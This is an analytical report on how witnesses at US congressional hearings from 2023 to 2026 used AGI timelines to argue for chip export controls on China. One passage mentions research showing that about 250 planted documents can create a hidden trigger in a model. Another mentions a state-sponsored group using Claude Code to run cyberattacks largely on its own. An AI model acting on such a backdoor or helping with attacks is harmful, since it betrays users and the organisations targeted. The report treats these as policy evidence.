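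Nobody mentioned AGI in the opening statements or the first six senators' questions, and nobody in those exchanges discussed selling advanced chips to China. Maria Cantwell proposed a "tech-NATO" of countries with shared standards, and Kratsios pointed to new chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Ted Cruz called the race with China existential for the American economy and warned of a world order built on surveillance, but neither claim depended on AGI arriving this century.

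### Hammond's forecasts

The House Oversight subcommittee that met on September 17 covers cybersecurity and government technology and has no power over export control law. Its chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, opened by saying that some experts expected AGI within a few years while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. Hammond, the chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, then made forecasts about several different things. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), contains these:

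- AI agents that can complete tasks that take a person a full workday: in 8 to 14 months, or between May and November 2026.
- "Superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians": plausible by the end of 2025.
- Autonomous laboratories that discover new materials and energy sources: in a year or two.
- AI that can build its own successors: "this decade".
- Human-level AI: around 2029.
- Robots that outperform people at every physical task: many years away.

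Hammond showed his reasoning only for the first. The research organization METR measures AI agents by how long their tasks would take a human engineer, and had found that this length doubled every four to seven months. OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings would bring agents to about nine hours. The 2029 date came from a book that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. Hammond said current trends suggested Kurzweil was right, but did not explain how to get from day-long software tasks to general human-level ability. He also expected AI to remain uneven for several years, able to prove new theorems but struggling with things people find trivial.

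Mace had asked about the "singularity", which Hammond described as the point when AI can build its own successors and nobody can predict what follows. She mentioned Elon Musk's date of 2026. Hammond called that "pretty aggressive" and said something like it would happen this decade. When she asked what it would take to get there, he gave Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, which is a different milestone. Mace had heard estimates of 1,000 or 2,000 days from people in the industry, which would mean mid-2028 or early 2031.

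A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, told Hammond, "you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026." Hammond had just called that date aggressive, but McGuire moved straight on to the other witnesses and nobody corrected him. Leach had found senators dropping witnesses' caveats in the 2023 and 2024 hearings, but McGuire went further by attributing to Hammond a forecast that Hammond had rejected.

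Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told McGuire that AGI would take longer because the idea was still somewhat hypothetical. She had said in her opening statement that she was far more skeptical of AGI for the foreseeable future. Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, agreed with her and said that AI was currently adding to what people could do. Neither gave a date. Turner Lee mainly wanted protection against fraud and bias, and Fabrizio wanted a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws.

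Members were interested in what advanced AI would do but did not question Hammond's dates. Mace asked Hammond what worried him most, and he said losing control of AI, or seeing powerful systems spread faster than institutions could adapt. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion" and asked for recent examples of AI improving itself. He then compared AI to the tractor, which had made each farmer more productive. Shontel Brown and Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, asked mostly about jobs. Subramanyam said that IT graduates in his Virginia district could not find work.

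### Why Hammond wanted chip controls

Hammond thought that, among the inputs AI needs, the United States had a clear lead over China only in computing hardware. He thought China was about equal in talent, possibly ahead in data and far ahead in electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in a year. He told Mace that without export controls, China would "surely leapfrog us within a matter of years." He expected computing power to become a closer measure of national power as AI reached human level.

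Hammond also gave immediate reasons to restrict chip sales. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked how agencies should respond to Chinese and Russian bots that spread misinformation. Hammond said the government should at least stop selling those countries the technology that runs the bots. He estimated that the pending sales of Nvidia's H20 would roughly double China's data center capacity for running advanced models. When Mace asked what Congress could do, Hammond recommended the GAIN AI Act, a Senate bill that would give American companies the first chance to buy chips bound for China.

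Hammond also feared that the United States could build AGI first and still lose out, because China would put it to use and get the economic growth. American workers had moved into law, finance and other services that he expected AI to make much cheaper, while China had kept its factories. Subramanyam asked what could give the United States time to rebuild its industry, and Hammond answered that the first step was to deny China the most advanced chips.

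That makes sense if Chinese factories would need large amounts of compute to use such AI. But rebuilding an industrial base would probably take much longer than the three or four years left before Hammond's date. The controls would therefore have to keep working well after AGI arrived, and Hammond did not say how long they could.

Crane then raised his fear that China would take Taiwan and gain control of its chip factories. Hammond said that more than 90% of the most advanced AI chips came from Taiwan, and that after an invasion or blockade the island's main chipmaker, TSMC, "would not be long for the world." He predicted that a global depression would follow. If he was right, China would not gain a working chip industry, but American AI companies would lose nearly all their supply of new chips, and with it much of the lead that export controls protect.

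Crane had asked about an invasion "within the next couple years", which would be before 2029. A blockade then would halt the growth of American computing power just before Hammond expected it to matter most, though neither man made this connection. Hammond was hopeful about TSMC's factory in Arizona, which he said was ahead of schedule. He thought the United States could repeat that success within a couple of years with another round of federal subsidies.

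### Allen's counterfactual

Gregory Allen, who had explained DeepSeek's chip supply to the House Science Committee in April, appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia on December 2. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) wrote that without the Biden administration's chip controls, it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. A cluster is a set of chips linked to work on one task. The largest in March 2025 had more than 200,000 chips, and its owner planned to exceed a million.

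IANS's *US sees India as key AI partner amid growing China challenge* quotes a bolder version from the hearing, that without the controls "the largest data centres today would already be in China." The quoted words are unhedged and refer to data centers that already existed, whereas Allen's written claim was about a cluster that nobody had yet built, and he hedged it twice.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

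1. Leadership in AI depends heavily on computing power.
2. China has many other advantages, and its shortage of advanced chips is the largest American advantage.
3. Export controls caused much of that shortage.
4. Without them, Chinese companies would have bought the chips and might well have built the largest cluster first.

For the second step, Allen relied on statements by Chinese executives. Like Tim Fist in April, he cited the DeepSeek founder's remark that the company lacked chips, not money. He also cited a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who had called limited computing resources the most severe problem. For the third, Allen could point to Huawei, which launched an AI chip using 7-nanometer technology in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold one. TSMC made Huawei's chip, and American restrictions cut off that supply in 2020. Allen also thought Chinese chipmakers might have equaled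 or nearly equaled the world's best if the first Trump administration had not blocked sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon.

The weakest assumption is that Chinese companies would have spent enough. A million leading chips cost between $25 billion and $60 billion at the prices Allen gives. The founder's remark concerned only DeepSeek's needs, and Fist estimated that the company had trained its V3 model on the equivalent of about 2,000 H800s. Allen expected five American companies to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026, but he gave no comparable figure for China. American companies would also have been bidding for the same limited supply, and he did not explain why they would have been outbid.

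China could have powered such a cluster more easily, which supports his argument. He gave good reasons to think that China would have had much more computing power without the controls, but weaker reasons to think that it would have been the first to reach a million chips.

Allen also answered the objection that controls backfire by pushing China to make its own chips. He noted that China came to dominate solar panels and became highly competitive in electric cars, though the United States had applied no export controls to either industry. He asked senators to imagine unrestricted sales of American nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, and he expected the same with chips. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's main point, that software developers gather around the chips they use, which has no real equivalent for submarines. Allen accepted that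 the controls had made Chinese leaders and companies want self-sufficiency more, but argued that wanting it was different from achieving it. He warned against judging what would have happened without controls from "cursory anecdotal evidence," a warning that also applies to his own counterfactual.

Allen mentioned AGI in his statement only to explain American spending, not to justify the controls. He quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought AI might have all human cognitive abilities "in the next five to 10 years." That is longer than the two to five years that Helen Toner had attributed in May to the heads of leading AI companies.

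### The other witnesses and the finish line

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) lists three more witnesses: Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, Chris Miller of Tufts University and James Mulvenon of the consulting firm Pamir. IANS reported that all four opposed selling Nvidia's H200 or newer Blackwell chips to China. Later that month, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales.

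In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", the same deadline Sam Altman had given in May for AGI. In June, Chhabra's colleague Jack Clark had given an earlier date but said only that such AI could be buildable by then. Chhabra called chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor the United States could control. At the hearing, he described the next two to three years as a "critical window". Like Hammond, he worried that China's larger manufacturing base would let it make better use of powerful AI.

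Chhabra also cited cyberattacks that Anthropic detected in September, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations. He said the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. This is good evidence that AI already matters to national security, but weaker evidence for chip controls, because the attackers used an American model over the internet. Chhabra separately asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to such models.

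In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Miller (2025) rejected the premise of a race to AGI. He was skeptical of any "AGI threshold", meaning a sudden leap in progress, and expected AI to transform the economy through many uses over many years. But he warned that large-scale sales of advanced chips to China would undermine America's lead. He cited median estimates that China's capacity to make the most advanced chips would be less than 5% of the West's in 2026 and 2027.

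Mulvenon (2025) did not mention AGI in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He wrote that the Chinese military was building its command systems around AI and already designing American technology into them. He thought smuggling gave the military ready access to advanced chips, while Miller saw no evidence of smuggling on a scale that affected the strategic balance. Both could be right, since a military may need far fewer chips than a company training the largest models.

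According to IANS, Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who chaired the hearing, said there that the AI race had a "far less clear" finish line than the race to the moon. The quotation does not mention AGI, so it cannot confirm that he named AGI as a possible finish line.

Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat, announced at the hearing that he and Ricketts would introduce the SAFE Chips Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law for 30 months. That period is close to Chhabra's window, but when the senators introduced the bill two days later, Ricketts justified it by citing America's lead in computing power (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025).

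### Whether the case for controls needs AGI soon

Kratsios argued for exports in the exchanges described above, so the comparison covers the five witnesses who asked for controls.

| Witness | Expected date | Does the case for controls need AGI to be near? |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Leaned toward 2029 | In part. AI that soon replaces services makes buying time urgent, but bots and surveillance are present concerns |
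| Chhabra | Before January 2029 | In part. The date creates the "critical window", but he also cited cyberattacks and military uses |
| Allen | None of his own | No. He needs computing power to remain important |
| Miller | Doubted there would be a threshold | No. He expects the benefits of a lead to build up over many years |
| Mulvenon | None | No. The Chinese military already uses AI |

Miller is the most useful of the five for separating the two questions, because he doubted the AGI premise and still opposed large chip sales. A senator who did not believe Hammond's and Chhabra's dates could still have accepted all of Miller's argument.

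The timeline matters more for deciding which controls to prioritize. A shipment of H200s matters most if powerful AI is two or three years away, as with Clark's argument about the H20. If the benefits of AI build up over decades, the machines that make new chips matter more. Miller and Allen told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment needed tightening. Chhabra called equipment the "most durable leverage" the United States had, which is a reason to restrict it even if his date for powerful AI is wrong.

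## Hearings in 2026 on chip sales, model copying and smuggling

President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China gave critics in Congress a specific policy to attack in 2026. In January, April and June, committees heard from Matt Pottinger, Dmitri Alperovitch, Yusuf Mahmood and David Feith, who all wanted the government to do more to keep American AI technology from China. They cited military uses, cyberattacks and theft, and some compared chips to fighter jets or rockets, but none of the four based his case on a predicted year for AGI. Yet AI systems had become far more capable since June 2025, when Jack Clark gave the Select Committee his date for powerful AI.

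### Pottinger's comparison with arms sales

Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14 alongside Jon Finer, who had held the same post under President Biden. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) asked members to imagine a debate about selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet, or a prototype of the F-47 fighter. People would laugh at the idea, he wrote, but the United States had taken a step toward similar harm by allowing H200 sales. He expected the chips to help China with nuclear weapons, surveillance, cyber warfare, drones and biological warfare, among other things.

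This argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, since nobody would sell a rival a new fighter in any year. But a fighter has only military uses, and the likely buyers of the H200 were Chinese cloud companies. Pottinger therefore had to show that the chips would reach the military, or that stronger Chinese AI companies were a danger in themselves. He said the chips would reach the military but didn't explain how. On the second point, he warned that Chinese companies would take business from American ones "at precisely the moment when transformational capabilities are beginning to emerge." This is a claim about timelines, but he gave no date and didn't say which capabilities he meant.

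Pottinger spent much of his statement rebutting the idea that China had nearly caught up in chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then revised this to "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger responded by citing remarks that Chinese AI leaders had made at a meeting four days before the hearing. Lin Junyang of Alibaba had put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20%, because China was short of computing power. The remarks fit the other evidence on Huawei's output, though Chinese executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or imported chips. Lin's forecast has a date, but it is about which country will lead and would make sense even if AGI never arrived.

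Pottinger also quoted an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Pottinger used the estimate only to rebut the claim that China was close behind. If it is right, China would fall further behind in the years when Clark and others expected powerful AI.

Pottinger also challenged the hope that China would become "addicted" to American chips and give up on making its own. He quoted a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who had said the purpose of importing technology was to catch up and perhaps take the lead. China had also just set aside nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies. Pottinger concluded that Chinese leaders would treat Nvidia's chips as a stopgap and asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision.

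### Lutnick on the terms of sale

Howard Lutnick, who had told senators as a nominee that China should stop using American tools to compete, had to defend the sales in testimony on February 10. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, by Alper and Lawder, reports that Lutnick said his department had worked out detailed license terms with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them. One proposed condition was a check on customers' identities, meant to keep the chips from China's military. As of the previous week, Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions. Lutnick would not say whether he trusted the Chinese to respect limits on how they used the chips, and deferred to Trump.

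Lutnick was firmer before the Senate Appropriations Committee on April 22, saying, "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). He meant Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who had co-sponsored a bill to limit chip sales, replied that China would still get "incredibly powerful chips that they don't otherwise have access to."

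Lutnick ranked chips against one another, while Coons asked what China could do with them. Under Lutnick's standard, Blackwells would also become eligible for sale once Nvidia had something better. That standard may be good enough in a long contest in which the United States only has to stay a generation ahead. Coons's question is the better one for someone who expects AGI within a few years, because second-best chips still add to the computing power China can assemble by then.

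As far as Lutnick knew, Chinese companies had not yet bought any H200s. He told Coons that China's cloud companies wanted the chips, but that the central government had not let them buy any because it wanted them to invest in Chinese chipmakers. This supports Pottinger's view that China would not let itself become dependent on Nvidia. It also means the H200 decision had so far given China little extra computing power, because of the Chinese government's actions rather than the Commerce Department's.

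Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked about the affiliates rule, which would have extended restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to firms they own. The administration had postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Lutnick called it "a smart thing" to consider, but said it was part of the balance of the trade agreement. When the rule might take effect therefore depended on trade talks, and Lutnick did not mention the pace of AI or Chinese chipmaking in his answer.

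### Self-improving AI and copied models

The Select Committee's hearing on April 16 was about Chinese theft of American AI. Its witnesses were Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator; Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute; and Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy.

Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, came closest of the four to basing chip controls on a timeline. He wrote that "there is a moment coming in AI development" when AI systems will begin to meaningfully speed up their own improvement. He expected the first country to reach this point to gain "a compounding advantage that may never be closed." Mark Beall had named automated AI research as a red line for China in June 2025, while Alperovitch treated a similar event as the point both countries were racing to reach.

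If Alperovitch is right about the compounding advantage, even a short delay could be decisive. Suppose China would reach self-improving AI three months before the United States without chip controls, but three months after it with them. Delaying China by six months would then settle the contest for good. But this requires the controls to still be in force when self-improving AI arrives. Alperovitch gave no date for its arrival, so members could not tell from his statement whether they would be.

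He compared selling chips to China to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race, and said that nobody in 1962 would have considered it. The space race had a finish line, so this analogy fits his argument about self-improving AI better than Pottinger's submarines would. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the Soviet Union already made excellent rockets in 1962, while Chinese chipmakers were well behind in 2026, so American sales would probably have helped China more than they would have helped the Soviet Union.

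Alperovitch also gave reasons that hold no matter when self-improving AI arrives. Chinese law can compel any company in China to help the military and intelligence services, so he considered no civilian buyer safe and opposed any licenses for advanced AI chips. He asked for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, noting that China's imports had grown from $10.7 billion in 2016 to a record $51.1 billion in 2025. The American share had fallen from 23% to 9% over the same period, so controls would need help from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. He also wanted cloud companies to check their customers, because Chinese developers could train models on chips in other countries.

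A lead in self-improving AI would compound only if the leader could keep its advances to itself. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, gave reasons to doubt that American companies could do this. Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and he attributed much of their progress to distillation, or training on another model's answers. He cited Anthropic's report of more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million of the exchanges coming from the Chinese company MiniMax.

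Mahmood thought the steadiness of the seven-month gap was a sign of copying, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. This is weak evidence, because a constant shortage of chips or Chinese researchers learning from published American work could also produce a steady gap. Mahmood acknowledged that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

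Theft of a model's weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief could run the model immediately without paying to train it. Chip controls would still limit how many copies a Chinese company could run, but would no longer keep it from having the model. An American company could prevent distillation of its best system by not releasing it, but spies could still steal the weights. Mahmood therefore recommended a task force on distillation, protection for employees who report security problems, and minimum security standards for AI laboratories.

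He also feared that Chinese agents would sabotage models that the American military uses by planting malicious documents in their training data. Researchers had found that as few as 250 such documents could create a hidden trigger for bad behavior.

Mahmood mentioned AGI in his testimony while discussing nationalization. He cited the US-China Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but thought China was more likely to pool its resources because all Chinese organizations together owned about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. He also cited American intelligence agencies' assessment that China hopes to dominate AI by 2030. That date is a target for national leadership in AI, like the similar Chinese goal Adam Thierer cited in 2025.

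Mahmood did think forecasting mattered. He praised "Situational Awareness", a 2024 series of essays by a former OpenAI employee, for predicting that security and competition with China would become central. He didn't mention the series' best-known argument, that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He proposed giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $50 million to $100 million a year, partly so it could warn the government of coming threats. The center had received $30 million in total since 2023. Tim Fist had asked House Science for a similar forecasting team a year earlier.

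### Feith's case to Senate Banking

Feith had worked on technology policy at Trump's National Security Council and was now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He testified on June 11 to the Senate Banking Committee, which has power over export control bills. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) based his case on America's lead in computing power and on existing uses of AI. He cited Israel's precise strikes on Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, and governments' growing ability to track and coerce individuals.

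He also called Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and predicted that "similar 'Mythos-like' moments in biology are likely ahead." Like Dario Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks, this forecast is about one dangerous ability. Unlike Amodei, who had given a time frame of two to three years, Feith gave none, but he could point to an existing model that had already caused alarm about cyberattacks.

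Like Alperovitch, Feith said that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. He was answering people who thought export controls clashed with light regulation at home, and he argued that free enterprise had never required selling sensitive technology to hostile powers. His argument did not depend on there being a race with a finish line.

To show the size of the American lead, Feith cited estimates by the Institute for Progress that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also repeated the projection of a seventeenfold gap in chip performance by 2027. He and Pottinger both took that projection from the same analysis by McGuire, so their statements are not independent evidence for it.

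Smuggling reduced this advantage. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, was about a third of China's AI computing power. He took the smuggling as a sign that the controls were "biting", since nobody smuggles what they can easily buy or make. That is true, but the smuggled chips also shorten any delay the controls cause. Chinese companies apparently found a legal route too. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it seems to have let their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Blackwells. BIS said on May 31, 2026 that such sales needed a license. If Feith was right about this gap, it lasted about a year, longer than the ten months BIS had taken to stop sales of the A800 and H800.

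He asked the committee to pass a package of bills, including the AI Overwatch Act on chip licenses and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for a vote on the chip bills, as did other members. In the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), Warren says Congress can't be a bystander "as the risks from AI grow nearer." Her statement is urgent but too vague to count as a forecast of AGI.

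### Why fewer witnesses gave dates

Specific dates were less prominent in these four statements than in the 2025 hearings, even though AI had improved. This is partly because of who testified. Most of the earlier dates came from people at AI companies, such as Clark, Sam Altman and Tarun Chhabra, though Samuel Hammond was an exception. Defense and trade analysts, such as Gregory Allen and James Mulvenon, had generally argued for controls in 2025 without giving a date of their own. Pottinger, Alperovitch, Mahmood and Feith belong to the same group, so their silence on dates doesn't show that people who had expected AGI soon had changed their minds.

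As AI improved, witnesses could also cite existing systems as evidence. In 2023 a witness warning senators about AI and cyberattacks had to extrapolate, while Feith could name a model. Legislators can check such a claim more easily than a date for AGI, and they don't have to trust an AI executive's judgment. But they can't tell from an existing danger how long a control has to last. Pottinger and Feith wanted to preserve America's lead in computing power and didn't say when that would stop being necessary.

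Some witnesses still made claims without dates. Pottinger spoke of emerging capabilities, Alperovitch of a coming moment, and Feith of expected shocks in biology. All three thought something important was close or had already begun. Because they gave no dates, a member of Congress could agree with them without deciding whether AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2035.

### Jensen Huang before Senate Banking

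Huang had declined to appear at the June hearing, and Warren responded that the public deserved answers in an open forum (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026)). He appeared on December 3, after reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China and that he had had an undisclosed affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell list" in June 2025 while publicly defending the company's dealings. Huang had previously said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

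Huang now told the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. He said the leaks happened after Nvidia sold its chips to computer makers, which supply data centers and cloud companies. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed him about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to China's military. Huang answered that those users were hard to identify because they were "not my customers". He promoted Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's technology for verifying where chips are, but admitted that some customers and countries might not accept it.

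*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence." He also spoke of preserving American dominance "for generations to come." His remark about machine intelligence might suggest AGI, but he gave no definition or date and did not say how a winner would be identified. A year earlier, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican on the same committee, had said that the AI race had no clear finish line.

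Warren, whose concern was narrower, said that Huang had enriched his company by endangering national security and that the Trump administration had let him. She wanted Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but said that Americans, whatever their views on regulating AI, opposed letting China's military use American AI against them. People could therefore accept her case for chip controls whether they expected AGI in two years or never.

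Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why Huang supported selling some chips to China when he accepted that China was a threat. He argued that older American chips should be able to compete abroad if the government allowed it, and she called this "totally unacceptable." Lutnick and Coons had had much the same disagreement in April. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, accused Huang of selling out the country to keep Nvidia's share price high, and Ricketts said he did not believe a word Huang said.

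Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, argued that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Van Hollen questioned him on the second principle, asking why Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies were "clamoring" for them, according to an edited transcript in the newsletter *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). Huang replied that America was a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it. Under his principle, Nvidia can sell to other countries while American buyers are still waiting, provided the United States stays ahead overall.

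Van Hollen complained that Megaspeed had received special treatment. His question would be more pressing if AGI were only a year or two away, but AGI did not come up in his questioning. Neither Scott nor Warren mentioned it in opening the hearing, and Huang's written statement does not mention AGI or any timeline. The White House did refer to superintelligence in its response to the hearing, apparently as a label, when a spokesman told Mollman and Feldman that the best chips must go to "U.S. SI innovators". BIS had used the same abbreviation, for "super intelligence", to describe chips already on sale.

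The committee still wanted to hear from Lutnick, the official responsible for the controls. He was due to appear on December 17, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

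## How often the claim was made and how members responded

Witnesses made twelve timeline claims at nine congressional hearings between July 2023 and April 2026, and nine of the claims included a predicted date. None of those nine came at a hearing of House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking, the committees that handle export control bills. No member clearly disputed a date in the exchanges the table covers.

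The table has one row for each witness at each hearing. It includes witnesses who passed on someone else's forecast, as Helen Toner did with AI executives' forecasts. It leaves out conditional claims, such as Eric Schmidt's warning about Chinese superintelligence, and forecasts of a single dangerous ability, such as Dario Amodei's about biological attacks. It also leaves out members' own claims and witnesses who doubted that AGI was near. The last column shows how members treated the claim or its subject, even if they were not answering the witness directly.

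| Hearing | Witness | Claim | Used to support | Members' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | Dated: possibly within five years | Regulation and safety research | Adopted (Blumenthal) |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | William Saunders | Dated: possibly within three years | Scrutiny of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers | Unsorted |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | Helen Toner | Dated: from one to twenty years, citing company insiders | Scrutiny of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers | Unsorted |
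| House Judiciary, May 2025 | Helen Toner | Dated: two to five years, citing chief executives | Protecting trade secrets, monitoring developers | Passed over |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | Sam Altman | Dated: before January 2029 | More chips, data and energy | Passed over |
| Select Committee, June 2025 | Jack Clark | Dated: late 2026 or early 2027 | Federal rules and tests, and later chip controls | Safety rules (Moulton) |
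| Select Committee, June 2025 | Mark Beall | Undated: sooner than anyone is prepared for | Government testing of AI | Beating China (Torres), safety rules (Tokuda) |
| House Oversight, September 2025 | Samuel Hammond | Dated: around 2029 | Chip controls, monitoring of advanced AI | Adopted (Mace) |
| Senate Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Tarun Chhabra | Dated: before January 2029 | Chip controls | Beating China (Ricketts) |
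| Senate Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Gregory Allen | Dated: five to ten years, citing Demis Hassabis | Explaining American spending on AI | Unsorted |
| House Foreign Affairs, January 2026 | Matt Pottinger | Undated: capabilities "beginning to emerge" | Ending chip sales to China | Beating China (Mast) |
| Select Committee, April 2026 | Dmitri Alperovitch | Undated: "a moment coming" | Chip controls | Passed over (Khanna) |

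One claim is from 2023, two are from 2024, seven are from 2025 and two are from 2026. Senate Judiciary and the Select Committee each heard three, and Senate Foreign Relations heard two. House Judiciary, Senate Commerce, House Oversight and House Foreign Affairs heard one each. Five of the twelve claims supported chip controls, and three of those five (Clark's, Hammond's and Chhabra's) included dates.

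These counts depend on the choice of hearings and the counting rules. About twenty other hearings on chips, AI or Commerce Department nominees are not in the table. Congress also holds AI hearings on subjects such as health and jobs, where witnesses may well have given dates. Counting the forecasts of single abilities by Amodei and David Feith would bring the total to fourteen. Three rows are unsorted because published accounts of those hearings do not match the forecasts with replies. One of these accounts, the thematic study of the Judiciary series, groups quotations by subject.

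Not all of the claims are independent. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Hammond cited Clark in September 2025 as expecting transformative AI, perhaps by late 2026 or early 2027. This timeline is closer to what Clark had told Darin LaHood than to Clark's more cautious prepared statement. No member at the Oversight hearing asked about Hammond's remark.

### Five kinds of response

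The responses fall into five kinds, though the last has no clear example:

- Adopting the claim: Nancy Mace, at House Oversight in September 2025.
- Turning it into a reason to beat China: Ritchie Torres, at the Select Committee in June 2025.
- Turning it into a reason for safety rules: Seth Moulton, at the same hearing.
- Passing over it: Darrell Issa, who chaired the House Judiciary hearing in May 2025.
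- Challenging it: nobody clearly did. Ashley Hinson came closest, at the Select Committee in June 2025.

A member could adopt a claim through wording alone. Mace opened her hearing by saying that AGI might be decades away or impossible, but after Hammond gave his date, she asked what worried him most about "when we do hit that milestone."

Moulton gave the most direct response. When Clark told him there was little time to act, Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes on a bill due at the end of that week, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The vote he meant was about state AI laws, not chips.

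Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a reason to beat China that does not depend on a date. The committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that because AI helps to improve other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." Alperovitch made much the same argument to the Select Committee three months later. If they are right, even a small lead is worth protecting, but Mast did not say when this effect would become strong enough to matter.

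Members most clearly passed over a claim in the hearing transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), where Toner reported the executives' forecast of two to five years. Nine members asked questions, and none asked about AGI. They asked about court orders that protect trade secrets, visas for foreign researchers and how DeepSeek had built its model. Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also asked Toner whether fear of losing to China was a good argument against regulating AI. She said it was not, partly because good rules could make customers trust AI products more.

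Another witness at that hearing, the cybersecurity specialist Nicholas Andersen, said the country had "2-5 years to close the most dangerous gaps" in its defenses. His range was the same as Toner's, but Andersen was talking about protecting American technology from theft and did not tie his deadline to AGI. Members did not ask him how he arrived at it either.

Members who passed over a forecast did not necessarily disbelieve it. Altman gave his date in his written statement but not in his opening remarks, so some senators may never have seen it. Members also have only five minutes each, and many arrive with questions prepared on other subjects. In June 2025, Ro Khanna asked Clark when safety tests should be ready. By April 2026, Khanna was the Select Committee's senior Democrat. At that month's hearing he asked whether distillation was the most significant way China would get advanced AI,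 according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*.

Members have little incentive to challenge a forecast. Those who support chip controls because of China's military have no reason to undermine a witness who agrees with them, and those who find the date implausible can ask about something else. Hinson asked Clark about conflicts of interest at Anthropic, not about the date he gave. Clark replied that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on", and she moved on to another witness.

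### What surveys of Congress found

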